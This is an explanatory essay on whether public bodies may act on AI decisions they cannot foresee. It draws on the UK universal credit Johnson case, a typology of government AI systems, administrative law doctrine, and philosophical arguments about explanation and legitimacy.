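# When government may act on AI decisions it cannot foresee

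## What makes an AI decision unpredictable, and what the law expects of government

Public bodies have used computers to make or prepare decisions about people for decades. Software calculates benefit payments, grades visa applications and scores families for the risk of child neglect. Older programs follow rules that people wrote, while newer ones follow patterns that a computer found in data. The newest include language models, which are general-purpose systems that produce text. An official can ask one to recommend or make a decision. Often neither the agency nor the person affected can foresee what such a system will decide in a given case. Lawyers, computer scientists and scholars of public administration disagree about whether government may act on such decisions, and under what conditions.

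The difficulty is older than machine learning. On 31 August 2017 Danielle Johnson, who had a young daughter and was about to start work as a school dinner lady, claimed universal credit, the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes. The school paid her £472 a month. A computer calculated her benefit each month from the wages her employer reported to the tax authority, starting from a maximum of about £950. The Court of Appeal recorded in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) that, although her job and household stayed the same, her award was about £750 in some months, about £480 in others and more than £900 in others.

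The cause was a mismatch between Johnson's paydays and her assessment periods. Universal credit runs in monthly assessment periods, whose start dates depend on the date of the claim. Hers ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. The school normally paid her on the last day of the month, but when that day fell on a weekend or bank holiday it paid her early, in the previous assessment period. The computer then counted two wages in that period and none in the next. This reduced her income as well as making it uneven. The formula deducted 63 per cent of a claimant's earnings above a work allowance, which for her was £192 a month in 2018. She got only one allowance in a period with two wages and could not use the allowance in a period with none, so each double payday cost her 63 per cent of £192, or about £121. Someone with her dates lost the allowance four times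 in 2018, for a total of about £484, close to the £500 a year she told the court she was losing.

The department that designed the scheme had all the information it needed to foresee this result, since the rule was one sentence long and bank holidays are public. Its barrister accepted in court that the result was arbitrary and served no policy, so the department did not want it, even if someone there had foreseen it. An official with Johnson's file and a calendar could have predicted next month's figure but could not have changed it, because the power to set aside an employer's figures covered only late or inaccurate ones, and hers were neither. To foresee the problem herself, Johnson would have had to know, on the day she claimed, that the date of claiming would matter for as long as the claim lasted. Katie Stewart, another of the four claimants, began asking employers about their payday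 before she applied for a job.

The judges also found the rule difficult. The first court to hear the case held that the regulation allowed a wage to be moved into the month it belonged to. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the scheme depended on a computer doing the sum without an officer's judgement. It then declared the method irrational and unlawful for monthly-paid employees whose claims began around payday. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, the legal scholar Jed Meers calls what happened an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design. His title comes from the judgment, in which the judge observed that the system had already absorbed numerous refinements "without fatally upsetting the computer". JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* recounts the passage.

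### Where the surprise comes from

In Johnson's case, a rule applied to ordinary facts produced a result its readers had not foreseen, although nothing was secret or random. Hand-written software has always been prone to this. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can hold thousands of intersecting rules, more than anyone can keep in mind, and that understanding a rule is different from understanding what it will do when applied to real data. It gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment, which looks neutral but may shut out women who took maternity leave.

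Machine learning is hard to predict for a different reason. In training, a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match past cases. In a large neural network, the resulting rule is spread across millions of these numbers or more, and even an expert who can see all of them cannot tell by inspection what the model will do with a new case.

Training on the same data can also produce several models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about the same person, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. Whether an applicant counts as high-risk may then depend on which model the agency kept, a choice that usually nobody makes deliberately.

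Each time a language model is used, it builds its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece by a weighted random draw, so the same file submitted twice can produce two different recommendations. The recommendation can also change because of something that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the paragraphs in an application. How often each form of instability occurs is an empirical question.

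Even a system that gives steady answers may give different ones after the agency retrains it or a supplier replaces the underlying model. The American law professor Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, treats some updates as equivalent to amending the rule that the system applies, and proposes a "material-model-change trigger" to mark when an agency must go through a new legal process. The comparison seems right. The British government would have had to make new regulations to change the sentence that caught Johnson out, but a supplier's update could change just as many outcomes without anyone in government making a decision.

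The problem is least well defined for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, for instance by querying a database, sending a message and then filling in a form based on the reply. Foreseeing what an agent will do means foreseeing a course of action, and there is no short list of possible results to compare it with. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the abilities of agents as "jagged", meaning that it is hard to tell in advance which tasks an agent will do reliably and which it will fail. They also find that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents handle administrative work.

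It is practical to keep these sources apart because they call for different checks. A calendar and a spreadsheet would have exposed the payday problem. Running one file through a language model twenty times will expose random variation. Neither check will reveal predictive multiplicity, because the model the agency kept may give the same answer every time. Only someone who trains the rival models will learn that they disagree.

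### Five classes of system

The word "AI" covers systems that differ on all these points. Rystrøm and colleagues sort them into five classes, separating them only where a technical difference changes what officials, auditors or citizens can do. They did this because they found that, of 91 influential papers on AI in government, 31 per cent motivated their work with one kind of system and then studied another, and 41 per cent drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support. Much of the argument about AI in government has the same weakness, because it uses evidence about one class of system to support claims about another.

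Hand-coded systems apply rules that people wrote. Examples include the platforms that decide eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from software that distorted policy. Glass-box systems derive their rules from data, but experts can still inspect those rules. One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a formula whose weights an auditor can look up.

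A system becomes a black box when even experts can no longer meaningfully inspect the rule it has learned. Amazon, for example, scrapped a recruitment model that marked down applications mentioning women's colleges or women's sports. The bias was not in any single rule that someone could have found and deleted. General-purpose systems are black boxes that a supplier, usually an outside one, has trained broadly and that an agency then adapts to its own task. One such system, New York City's MyCity chatbot, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agentic systems can also take actions. Bürokratt, the Estonian government's assistant, began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are rebuilding it around a language model that can query state databases on a citizen's behalf.

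Rystrøm and colleagues based the classes on public values such as accountability and procedural justice rather than on foreseeability, but the sources of unpredictability divide along much the same lines.

| Class | Where the rule comes from | What makes a result hard to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write it | Rules interacting with each other and with real-world data; changes to the code |
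| Glass-box | Training on data, with a result that experts can read | Interaction among many variables; the choice among equally good models; retraining |
| Black-box | Training on data, with a result that experts cannot read | Unreadable rules; the choice among equally good models; retraining |
| General-purpose | Broad training, usually by an outside supplier | Unreadable rules; the choice among models; variation between runs and wordings; the supplier's updates |
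| Agentic | A general-purpose model equipped to act in steps | Everything that affects general-purpose models, and open-ended action |

The difference between a glass box and a black box is a matter of degree, so the categories are less distinct than a table suggests. Rystrøm and colleagues concede that a person cannot follow even a readable formula if it has thousands of variables.

### Opacity is a separate problem

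Some legal writing defines AI partly by its unpredictability. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, uses the term for self-directed systems whose outcomes humans cannot predict, "however well informed". The program that calculated Johnson's benefit was not AI by that definition, although its results surprised her every few months.

Opacity is the difficulty of knowing how a system reaches its output. Sales distinguishes between deliberate secrecy to protect a supplier's intellectual property, people's inability to read code, and complexity so great that nobody can follow the system. Johnson's case involved none of these to any serious degree, because the rule was in published regulations, but a person with complete access to a rule can still fail to foresee its result.

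An AI model's decisions can be predictable even when nobody can read the rule it follows. Suppose an agency runs an unreadable model on 10,000 old files for which it knows the right answer, and the model gets 9,500 right. If new files resemble the old ones, the agency can forecast the error rate on next month's caseload quite closely, and perhaps better than it could for a newly hired official. If the model always returns the same output for the same file, an official can also foresee the decision in a particular case by running the file through the model beforehand. The claimant could do the same if the agency gave her access. A trial run is less reliable when the model chooses its answer partly at random, or when someone updates the model between the trial and the decision.

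A claimant without access cannot tell from any of this whether she is among the 500 errors. An agency can use dependability over a caseload in planning, but an individual can infer very little from it about her own case. It is easy to confuse with dependability in a single case because "reliable" describes both.

The distinction also helps separate faults that some complaints about AI combine. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) contrasts AI with an ordinary database, where administrators can trace an unexpected result step by step. When an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, the reasoning may be harder "to explain or reproduce". The first problem is opacity and the second is instability, and fixing one may not fix the other. An agency can remove the random draw from a language model and get repeatable answers that it still cannot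 explain. It can also ask the model for its reasons and get a fluent justification of whichever recommendation the model gave that time. Rystrøm and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees that this justification reflects the actual basis of the decision.

### What the law asks of a public body

An administrative decision is one that a public body makes, under legal authority, about a person's rights, benefits or duties. A person who thinks such a decision unlawful can ask a court for judicial review. According to Sales, British courts consider whether the procedure was fair, whether the body stayed within its legal powers, whether the decision fell outside the range of reasonable responses and, in some cases, whether it was proportionate. They do not normally ask whether the decision was the best one. In Johnson's case, the judges asked whether any reasonable minister would have left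 the payday problem unsolved, not how much benefit a dinner lady ought to receive. It is much harder for a claimant to prove that a decision was unreasonable in this sense than to show that its result was odd.

British law places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. Statutes impose the duty in particular fields, and courts add it where a decision resembles a judge's or where fairness requires it. In one leading case the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary fixing a prisoner's minimum term had to show "how his mind is working". Courts also distrust reasons given only after someone has complained, because even an honest official may fit the explanation to the challenge. Sales thinks judges may need to be more open to later explanations from automated systems, which often cannot give reasons when they make a decision. He would have judges scrutinise these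 explanations closely where the accountable official cannot personally say why the system reached its result.

American law puts more weight on the written record. Caputo traces this to a dilemma that dates back to the railroad commissions of the 1880s. Government needs experts to manage complicated technology, but judges, legislators and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. Courts responded by requiring agencies to keep a record, give reasons and disclose information, and they mostly check whether a decision is plausible on that record, not whether it is correct. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during deliberations on a technical pollution case that when he got confused, he went with the agency. A system that leaves no intelligible reasoning is especially awkward for this arrangement, because the record was supposed to make up for the judge's lack of expertise.

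The right to a hearing is the other major procedural protection. In the United States it is part of due process, the constitutional rule that government may not take away a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which ordinarily means notice and a chance to answer. British courts reach similar results through the common-law duty of fairness. Sales gives a hearing two purposes. It may bring out facts the decision-maker lacked, and it lets the person affected experience another human being listening to her. Unpredictability mainly affects the first purpose, because someone who cannot tell which facts will determine a system's decision does not know what to bring to the hearing.

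Legislation cannot settle every detail in advance, so it leaves officials discretion to judge individual cases. Officials may adopt a policy but may not apply it blindly, which lawyers call fettering their discretion. Nor may they delegate a decision to someone the law has not authorised to make it. Sales doubts that a statutory power to delegate to another official automatically extends to a machine. He also worries that automated systems fetter discretion because they rigidly apply one statistical model to everybody. That concern fits hand-coded programs and fixed black-box models better than language models, which may give two identical applicants different recommendations. Those applicants would more naturally complain of unequal treatment, a complaint that British law only partly supports. The Supreme Court regards equal treatment as generally desirable but not as a free-standing legal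 principle, though in some circumstances a person is entitled to have an application decided under the policy the government has adopted.

This body of law mostly deals with predictability indirectly. Courts value it as a benefit of consistent policy, but the ordinary grounds of review do not include unpredictability. They could not easily include it, because statutes require officials to decide whether a person is of "good character" or a "danger to the community", and two conscientious officials may differ. The law has relied instead on an identifiable person who made the judgement and can answer for it.

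### How much AI government uses

The fullest public record comes from the United States, where federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory, last updated in April 2026, is the latest government-wide count. It lists 3,611 uses, and agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445.

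Those totals leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. They include projects still in preparation, pilots, and retired systems, which make up roughly 9 per cent, as FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that compiles the list). Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent were at the pilot stage or earlier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818.

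Estimates of growth differ because they use different counts for 2024. GovExec's figure of 105 per cent compares 2025 with an early count of 1,757 uses. FedScoop had already reported that late submissions raised that count to 2,133, which makes the increase 69 per cent. Some of that increase reflects a change in reporting, as NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to list research projects.

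The high-impact label is meant to identify uses that significantly affect people's lives, but it applies only where the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this definition was extremely narrow. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's rules, objected that such systems usually inform a human, so it can be very hard to say whether the AI was the principal basis. Agencies listed another 110 uses that looked high-impact but that they themselves judged were not. The 445 uses labelled high-impact also include tools that decide nothing about anyone's entitlement, such as a voice bot for a call centre. As a count of automated decisions about individuals, 445 is therefore unreliable and could be too high or too low. Brookings also found that more than 85 per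 cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required risk information, which covers testing, monitoring and appeals.

Only partial figures exist for Britain. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) counts at least 55 automated systems that government has used, many of them poorly understood. These systems still matter to the people they affect. Sales's British examples include a Home Office tool that assigned risk ratings to visa applications and an algorithm that selected universal credit claims for investigation.

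The question is whether a public body may act on an AI decision it could not have foreseen, and what conditions the system and the procedure around it would have to meet. Some argue that government must not make decisions it cannot explain, because without reasons a person has nothing to contest and a court has nothing to review. Others reply that human officials are also inconsistent and hard to read, and that a system that decides better should not be ruled out because nobody can follow its workings. A more cautious group would allow such systems as experiments, if they are closely monitored and can be stopped. Members of all three groups also disagree about whether government should meet a stricter standard than a company using the same software.

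## The case that government must not decide in ways it cannot explain

Some philosophers and lawyers think that a public body owes people an explanation of how it decides, even when its decisions are good. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues for this view in detail in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. A benefits agency has that kind of power over a claimant.

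Lazar thinks power always needs justifying, even when it does good, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places some people above others and reduces a community's control over its own affairs. Good results only partly justify it. A government must also use its power in the right way, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to use it, which he calls proper authority. Procedural legitimacy requires officials to keep within limits, follow clear rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike and answer to those who challenge them. He thinks authority comes from democratic authorisation.

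He then argues that neither can exist in secret. He imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 100 litter constables. The computer picks them at random, notifies them directly and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up someone else's litter. The constable cannot show that anyone appointed her, so it is hard to see why the resident should obey, and the town has failed to give her any authority. Lazar concludes that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those in power are acting legitimately and with authority. He calls this the publicity requirement, and the powerful can meet it only if they can explain how they decide.

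Opacity makes it harder for government to explain its decisions. On this argument, it damages legitimacy and authority directly, as well as making bad decisions more likely. Lazar compares a community that relies on an opaque system to someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to prosper, but is still not self-determining.

Government owes explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. Officials therefore need not explain every decision, as long as they could if asked, and explaining the system as a whole will often be enough. If publishing the details would help people cheat, officials can explain the system to elected representatives in private.

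### What would count as an explanation

Lazar wants to know which rules a system applies, what data its developers trained it on, which people made the choices that led to the outcome, and who authorised them. He does not ask for a technical account of how the AI model works. Explaining the rules alone can show that a system is acting unlawfully. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, automatically sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits, and an explanation of its decisions showed that it had averaged their incomes in a way the law did not allow.

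A statement of a system's purpose, data and tested accuracy would meet part of this demand, but it would not show who was responsible for what. It might also leave out robustness, which Lazar considers essential. He wants to know whether a small change in the input would have reversed the outcome, and whether an engineer chose arbitrarily among models that performed about equally well but gave different results for particular people.

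Those two faults are instability and predictive multiplicity, and his argument does count against some kinds of unpredictability. Suppose an agency publicly admits that its language model gives the same applicant different answers on different days. The public can then see how the agency decides, and that it does not treat like cases alike. The argument is much weaker against a stable, published rule with surprising results, such as the one behind Danielle Johnson's benefit.

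Lazar's position on black-box models is less settled. He says technical explanations are unnecessary, but he wants evidence that a system responded to features that matter to the case and, "where possible," a measure of how much each feature contributed. An official who describes a neural network's purpose and training data has not stated the rule it learned. Whether a black-box model can meet his standard therefore depends on how broadly one reads "where possible."

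### Reasons that concern the person

Publicity also matters to people as the subjects of decisions. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals, because they disagree about justice and tend to misjudge one another's interests. Applied to officials, this view requires them to give reasons. Legislators decide what a law is for and officials carry it out. A citizen can check that officials have done so only if they show her how the law applies to the facts of her case.

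Machine learning makes both parts of this difficult. Suppose an agency stops a man's benefit because people with similar records have often committed fraud. Even if the agency disclosed that reason in full, it would be about other people and would not show that he had done anything wrong. Bernard Bell (2021) argues in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* that AI's opacity and its use of correlations that make no intuitive sense threaten the principle in American administrative law that officials judge people individually. He accepts, though, that AI could in theory reduce the inconsistency of low-level officials.

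This objection is to the kind of reason used, so making the system easier to understand does not answer it. The Allegheny tool's weights are open to inspection, but its scores still depend on what happened in other families. The objection applies equally to an official who relies on a stereotype. It is weaker when a statistical score only selects a file for attention and an official then decides the case on its facts.

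Few people would demand reasons for every step of every decision. A border officer who matches a face to a passport usually cannot say how she recognised it, so using a camera instead removes no explanation. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), published on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, makes exceptions for simple and low-stakes decisions. A driver filmed going through a red light needs only a short description of what happened, and someone applying online for a fishing licence does not need a full explanation. These exceptions apply only if the person can appeal to a human being reasonably soon and reasonably close by.

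A more permissive version of the publicity argument would require government to justify publicly its choice to use an opaque tool for a particular task, and to have humans decide appeals. An agency could then issue initial decisions that it could not explain individually, but a person who did not appeal might never learn why she had lost.

### Danaher's argument about rule by algorithm

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word "algocracy" for government organised around computer algorithms. He models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good results make a government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this because a government must be able to justify its procedures in terms that the people subject to them can understand. Danaher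 thinks people may hand power to algorithms for the same reason that they might hand it to experts, and with the same loss:

1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less scope to do either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the loss with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software.

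Danaher defends the first premise against the objection that citizens need only understand a system's purpose. He replies that respecting them as moral equals requires letting them examine and question the factors the system uses. On his view, it would not be enough for a tax authority to say that its software picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. He does not require an extremely detailed understanding, but he does not say exactly how much is necessary, and this matters a great deal in practice. An agency that published its neural network's purpose, data and error rates would have given more than a general rationale, but it would not have shown how the factors combined to produce a decision.

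Danaher supports the second premise by citing secrecy laws, machine learning, and programmers' habit of building new algorithms on top of old ones until nobody can easily follow the whole. These are good reasons to expect decisions to become harder to understand in general, but the premise could be false of a particular system. For example, an agency that replaced its officials' private hunches with a short published formula might make its decisions easier to understand.

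Neither premise is about unpredictability. Any parent can understand how a lottery for school places works, even though nobody can foresee its result, so Danaher's argument gives parents no grounds to object that it is unpredictable.

Danaher's conclusion is also milder than the word "threat" may suggest. He thinks that legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, so he weighs the loss of understanding against the benefits. Algorithms could help understaffed tax authorities find evasion, and carefully designed ones might be less biased than human officials. He therefore doubts that governments should dismantle these systems, although he is pessimistic about finding a satisfactory way to live with them.

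### An agency's claim to its own powers

In *The Automated Administrative State*, Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron (2021) ask why agencies should have power at all. The United States Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but agencies write binding rules and decide individual cases. Courts have accepted this largely because the modern world is too complicated for a legislature to manage alone. An agency can build expertise, adapt as conditions change and take account of individual circumstances.

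Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up these advantages when it hands its judgement to a tool that its officials neither understand nor control. Congress might then just as well hire the software company directly. Private contractors raise a different problem, because they may be hard to supervise but can still know their subject, use discretion and give reasons.

Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits against American states. Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people with software, which cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. Calo and Citron acknowledge that lawsuits tend to expose the worst cases, but suspect that many others remain hidden. They also have to assume that the states' failures are evidence about federal agencies, the main subject of their constitutional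 argument.

The Arkansas program could be explained. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, identified many of its errors by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked him for help. The agency could have done the same with far better access to the records. It failed because it lacked expertise, which can happen with a readable program and might not happen with an unreadable one.

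Calo and Citron's argument therefore differs from the arguments about publicity in which systems it applies to most strongly. It is stronger against the program that calculated Johnson's benefit, because no official could change the result, than against a black-box model that officials have tested thoroughly and can depart from, and whose failures they understand. Calo and Citron accept that officials could become experts in the systems they run, and that designers could preserve discretion, but after two decades of failures they are sceptical. They also reject Cary Coglianese and David Lehr's legal defence, arguing that it applies the constitutional test for delegation but ignores the reasons behind the test.

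Their own test is that an agency should acquire a tool if and only if the tool strengthens the agency's claim to be better placed than the legislature to govern. They favour models that help officials predict the effects of a policy, because building them takes expertise and the officials still make the decision. They admit the line between good and bad uses is hard to draw, since officials may trust a faulty forecast too much.

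An agency can keep its experts and still weaken their judgement, as a recent American case shows. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, an AI tool called SweetREX reviewed more than a thousand sections of the federal housing department's regulations. Staff had to treat its recommendations as correct unless they justified their disagreement in writing, but they did not have to give reasons for accepting them.

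### How explanation disciplines the people who design a system

Most of the debate about explanation concerns the person who receives a decision. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg 2019) argues that explanation is just as important in designing the system. Automated tools are especially attractive when many people share responsibility for a large number of cases, and those people need to understand one another. An official who has to write down why a criterion belongs in a rule may realise that it does not serve the law's purpose. A caseworker who knows what the criterion is for can recognise a case it was never meant to cover.

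Strandburg concludes that explanations can still perform many of the traditional functions of reasons when nobody can interpret the model, because agencies can explain how they designed a tool, what it does and how they use it. Information about the tool's purpose, data and testing meets much of what her argument requires. But data scientists and subject specialists still find it harder to communicate about an inscrutable model, and it is harder to judge whether the model's criteria will work in unusual cases or new situations.

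Unusual cases show the link between opacity and unpredictability most clearly. A model's accuracy on old files is weak evidence of how it will treat a household unlike any in those files. If officials can read the rule, they can see which facts matter and think of combinations that might cause trouble. They can still test a black-box model on invented cases, but they have to guess which ones to try.

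This gives an agency a practical reason to want explanations, whatever it thinks about democratic theory. It also suggests that an agency needs them more when its cases are rare and complicated, because it cannot learn a lot from testing the way an agency with millions of similar claims can.

### Whether anyone asks for the explanation

Explanations will not discipline an agency unless someone demands them. Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Lilian Edwards argue in *The Inscrutable Code?* that British institutions often fail to demand them at every stage of a system's life. The problems begin with design and purchase, when programmers turn legal rules into code, sometimes without help from anyone who knows the relevant law. The developers of at least 29 of the British government's known automated systems, a majority, are undisclosed or unknown, so outsiders cannot question them.

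Unlike legislation, government software does not have to pass through Parliament, even though it can affect people in much the same way. Select committees can examine a system once it is in use, but they have little power to change or stop it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards also doubt that Parliament as it stands could scrutinise software well, given its crowded timetable and the government's control over it.

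This leaves the courts, which may defer to the government without examining the software or its data. Judges sometimes lack the technical knowledge to do so, but Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think the bigger problem may be that the government does not give judges the relevant information. The law also presumes that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. But *The Inscrutable Code?* cites cases in which judges studied technical evidence closely. The general danger is that unlawful decisions continue because nobody knows about them.

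American courts may face a related problem. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* points out that software that guides officials through a case also influences the record that judges later review. If the software determined which facts officials wrote down, the court may not notice what is missing.

Weak scrutiny is a fault of institutions, so this argument applies as much to a predictable program that nobody has inspected as to an unpredictable one. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose two remedies. Government would have to assess a system against data protection, equality and human rights law before using it, and could not use it if it failed. They warn, however, that assessments can turn into box-ticking. Audits of the system would also become part of the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to be open with the court in judicial review. An unreadable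 model could satisfy both requirements if auditors had enough access to test its behaviour. The remedies would be less help to someone who wants to know why a particular decision was made.

### Officials who cannot explain themselves

Critics of the strict view point out that people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards. If government needs true explanations to be legitimate, they say, human officials may fail the test too. Lazar thinks this is too gloomy about human reasoning. His main reply, which does not depend on psychology, is that an official can say what procedure she followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she gave and who authorised her to decide, even without complete insight into her own mind.

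This is a good defence of officials, but it also helps the case for machines. If a department can account for an official's decision without knowing what went on in her mind, it may be able to account for a model's output without interpreting the numbers inside the model. Lazar accepts that algorithmic decisions could in principle meet the same demands. The rationale is the hardest part to carry over to a model. A supervisor can ask an official whether she would apply her stated reason to the next case, and can hold her to the answer. A language model can also give a reason, but that reason may not be what led to its output.

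Danaher's argument does apply to officials who cannot explain their decisions, because one objection to rule by experts is that they may know more than they can put into words. He claims only that algorithms are more likely to have this fault. Calo and Citron's argument more readily allows a decision by an experienced nurse who can tell that a patient needs extra hours of care but cannot say exactly why. She has expertise and can respond to the individual patient, which is what their argument requires of an agency.

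The strict view is harder to defend when a method that nobody can explain is more accurate. Many patients would prefer a treatment that works better for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise and kindly dictator, whom citizens would still have good reason to overthrow. He also thinks medicine is a special case because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors share their patients' goal of recovery.

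Government often lacks these advantages. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he will be rearrested, nobody will learn what he would have done if released. A tool that selects tax returns for audit is easier to test than the bail program, since each audit shows whether the selection was justified, but the taxpayer and the tax authority still want different things. Lazar concedes that the medical comparison gives some idea of when people can tolerate opacity.

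## The case that opacity is tolerable when decisions improve

Other scholars think government may use systems that nobody can interpret, provided the systems decide better than officials do. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) examined the doctrines of American law that seem most hostile to machine learning and concluded that a careful agency could satisfy all of them. They argue that the law contains no general bar, so each use has to be judged on how well it works, but they do not claim that agencies should automate whatever they can. They were writing about models trained to predict one outcome, such as tax fraud, so some of their arguments are hard to extend to language models.

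### A goal that people set

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may delegate some of its legislative power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. An opponent of automation could argue that the power was meant for human beings and that an agency may not delegate it to a machine.

Coglianese and Lehr answer that people must choose a machine-learning model's goal before training it, by writing an objective function, a mathematical statement of what the model should maximise or minimise. Courts have accepted instructions to agencies as loose as acting in the "public interest", so they should easily accept a goal precise enough to put into an equation.

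Courts have been much more hostile when Congress gives power to private parties. Coglianese and Lehr think this is because private parties have interests of their own, which an algorithm lacks. They compare a model to a measuring instrument. An official who uses a thermometer to decide how to store fish has not delegated anything to the thermometer. Likewise, a court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company, Arbitron, to measure radio audiences when applying its limits on station ownership, because the Commission still decided what served the public interest.

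The comparison between a fraud model and a thermometer is only partly convincing. People agree on what temperature is, and an inspector can check one thermometer against another. What a fraud model measures depends on what its developers counted as fraud. Coglianese and Lehr recognise a version of this problem, warning that if an agency leaves the model's specification to a junior analyst, senior officials may not understand it and the analyst may not realise how much depends on it.

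The argument fits language models less well. An agency that asks one to assess a claim gives it written instructions, not an objective function, and the supplier chose its training goals. A court might still find the instructions intelligible enough, but the agency cannot point to the mathematical precision the argument relies on.

### Due process and the risk of error

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that people on welfare must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to stop their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits on paperwork alone, without a hearing beforehand. The Court said that what due process requires depends on the situation, and it set out three things to weigh:

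1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that additional safeguards would cost.

Suppose an agency wants a model to stop disability payments without a prior hearing. The claimant needs the money just as much whether a person or a model decides, so the first factor, the private interest at stake, does not change. The savings from fewer hearings favour the agency under the third, the government's interest. Coglianese and Lehr therefore expect the second factor, the risk of error, to decide most cases, and they expect machine learning to do well on it. Developers can estimate a model's error rate in advance by testing it on past cases.

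The case law does not settle how low the error rate has to be. The Court in *Mathews* accepted 3.3 per cent, and a later court 4.4 per cent. Judges have found rates of 50 per cent and above too high, but they disagree about rates in between. One court called 18.96 per cent a "slight" risk, while a dissenting Supreme Court justice treated 11.67 per cent as a high one. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that a model with an error rate below 5 per cent would probably pass, although they accept that *Goldberg* may still rule out machine decisions about state welfare benefits.

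These percentages are less useful than they look, because courts have usually counted reversals on appeal rather than errors. The 3.3 per cent in *Mathews* left out people who got a denial changed by sending in new evidence without appealing. A reversal rate also excludes anyone who was wrongly denied and gave up. A model's test result counts every mistake, so a model could seem worse than officials when it is better, as Coglianese and Lehr point out.

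A model's errors may be harder to appeal. Coglianese and Lehr concede that it will seldom be clear why a model made a particular prediction, and that a claimant will therefore struggle to know what evidence would correct it. An error in any of the facts in her file might have affected the prediction.

In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 claims. Its officials would wrongly deny 900 of them and a model would wrongly deny 600. Appeals correct 40 per cent of the officials' errors, because their refusal letters tell claimants what to dispute, but only 10 per cent of the model's, so 540 wrongful denials remain in either case.

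| | Officials | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 900 | 600 |
| Corrected on appeal | 360 | 60 |
| Left uncorrected | 540 | 540 |

The model makes a third fewer mistakes but wrongly leaves just as many people without benefit. If the agency compared only the numbers of reversals, 360 and 60, it would think the model was six times better.

The number of errors left is the number made multiplied by the share that appeals fail to correct. Here officials leave 900 × 0.6 = 540 errors and the model leaves 600 × 0.9 = 540, so opacity exactly cancels the gain in accuracy. If appeals corrected more than 10 per cent of the model's errors, the model would leave fewer people wrongly denied than officials do. At 40 per cent, the same rate as for officials, it would leave 360. If the old appeals corrected less than a third of the officials' errors, more than 600 would remain, and the model would be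 better even if nobody ever won an appeal against it.

Even when both systems leave 540 errors, the model is better for claimants. With it, 300 fewer people are wrongly denied and then win on appeal, which matters to anyone who cannot pay the rent while they wait.

An opaque model also does not have to produce a correction rate as low as 10 per cent. If the dispute is about whether a claimant can walk fifty metres, an appeal officer can look at the medical evidence and ignore the model. Predictions of risk are harder to correct on appeal. Coglianese and Lehr give the example of a regulator that orders a pipeline to shut because a model predicts that it will fail. The operator may have no physical evidence that the pipeline was safe, and would then have to look for a fault in the model.

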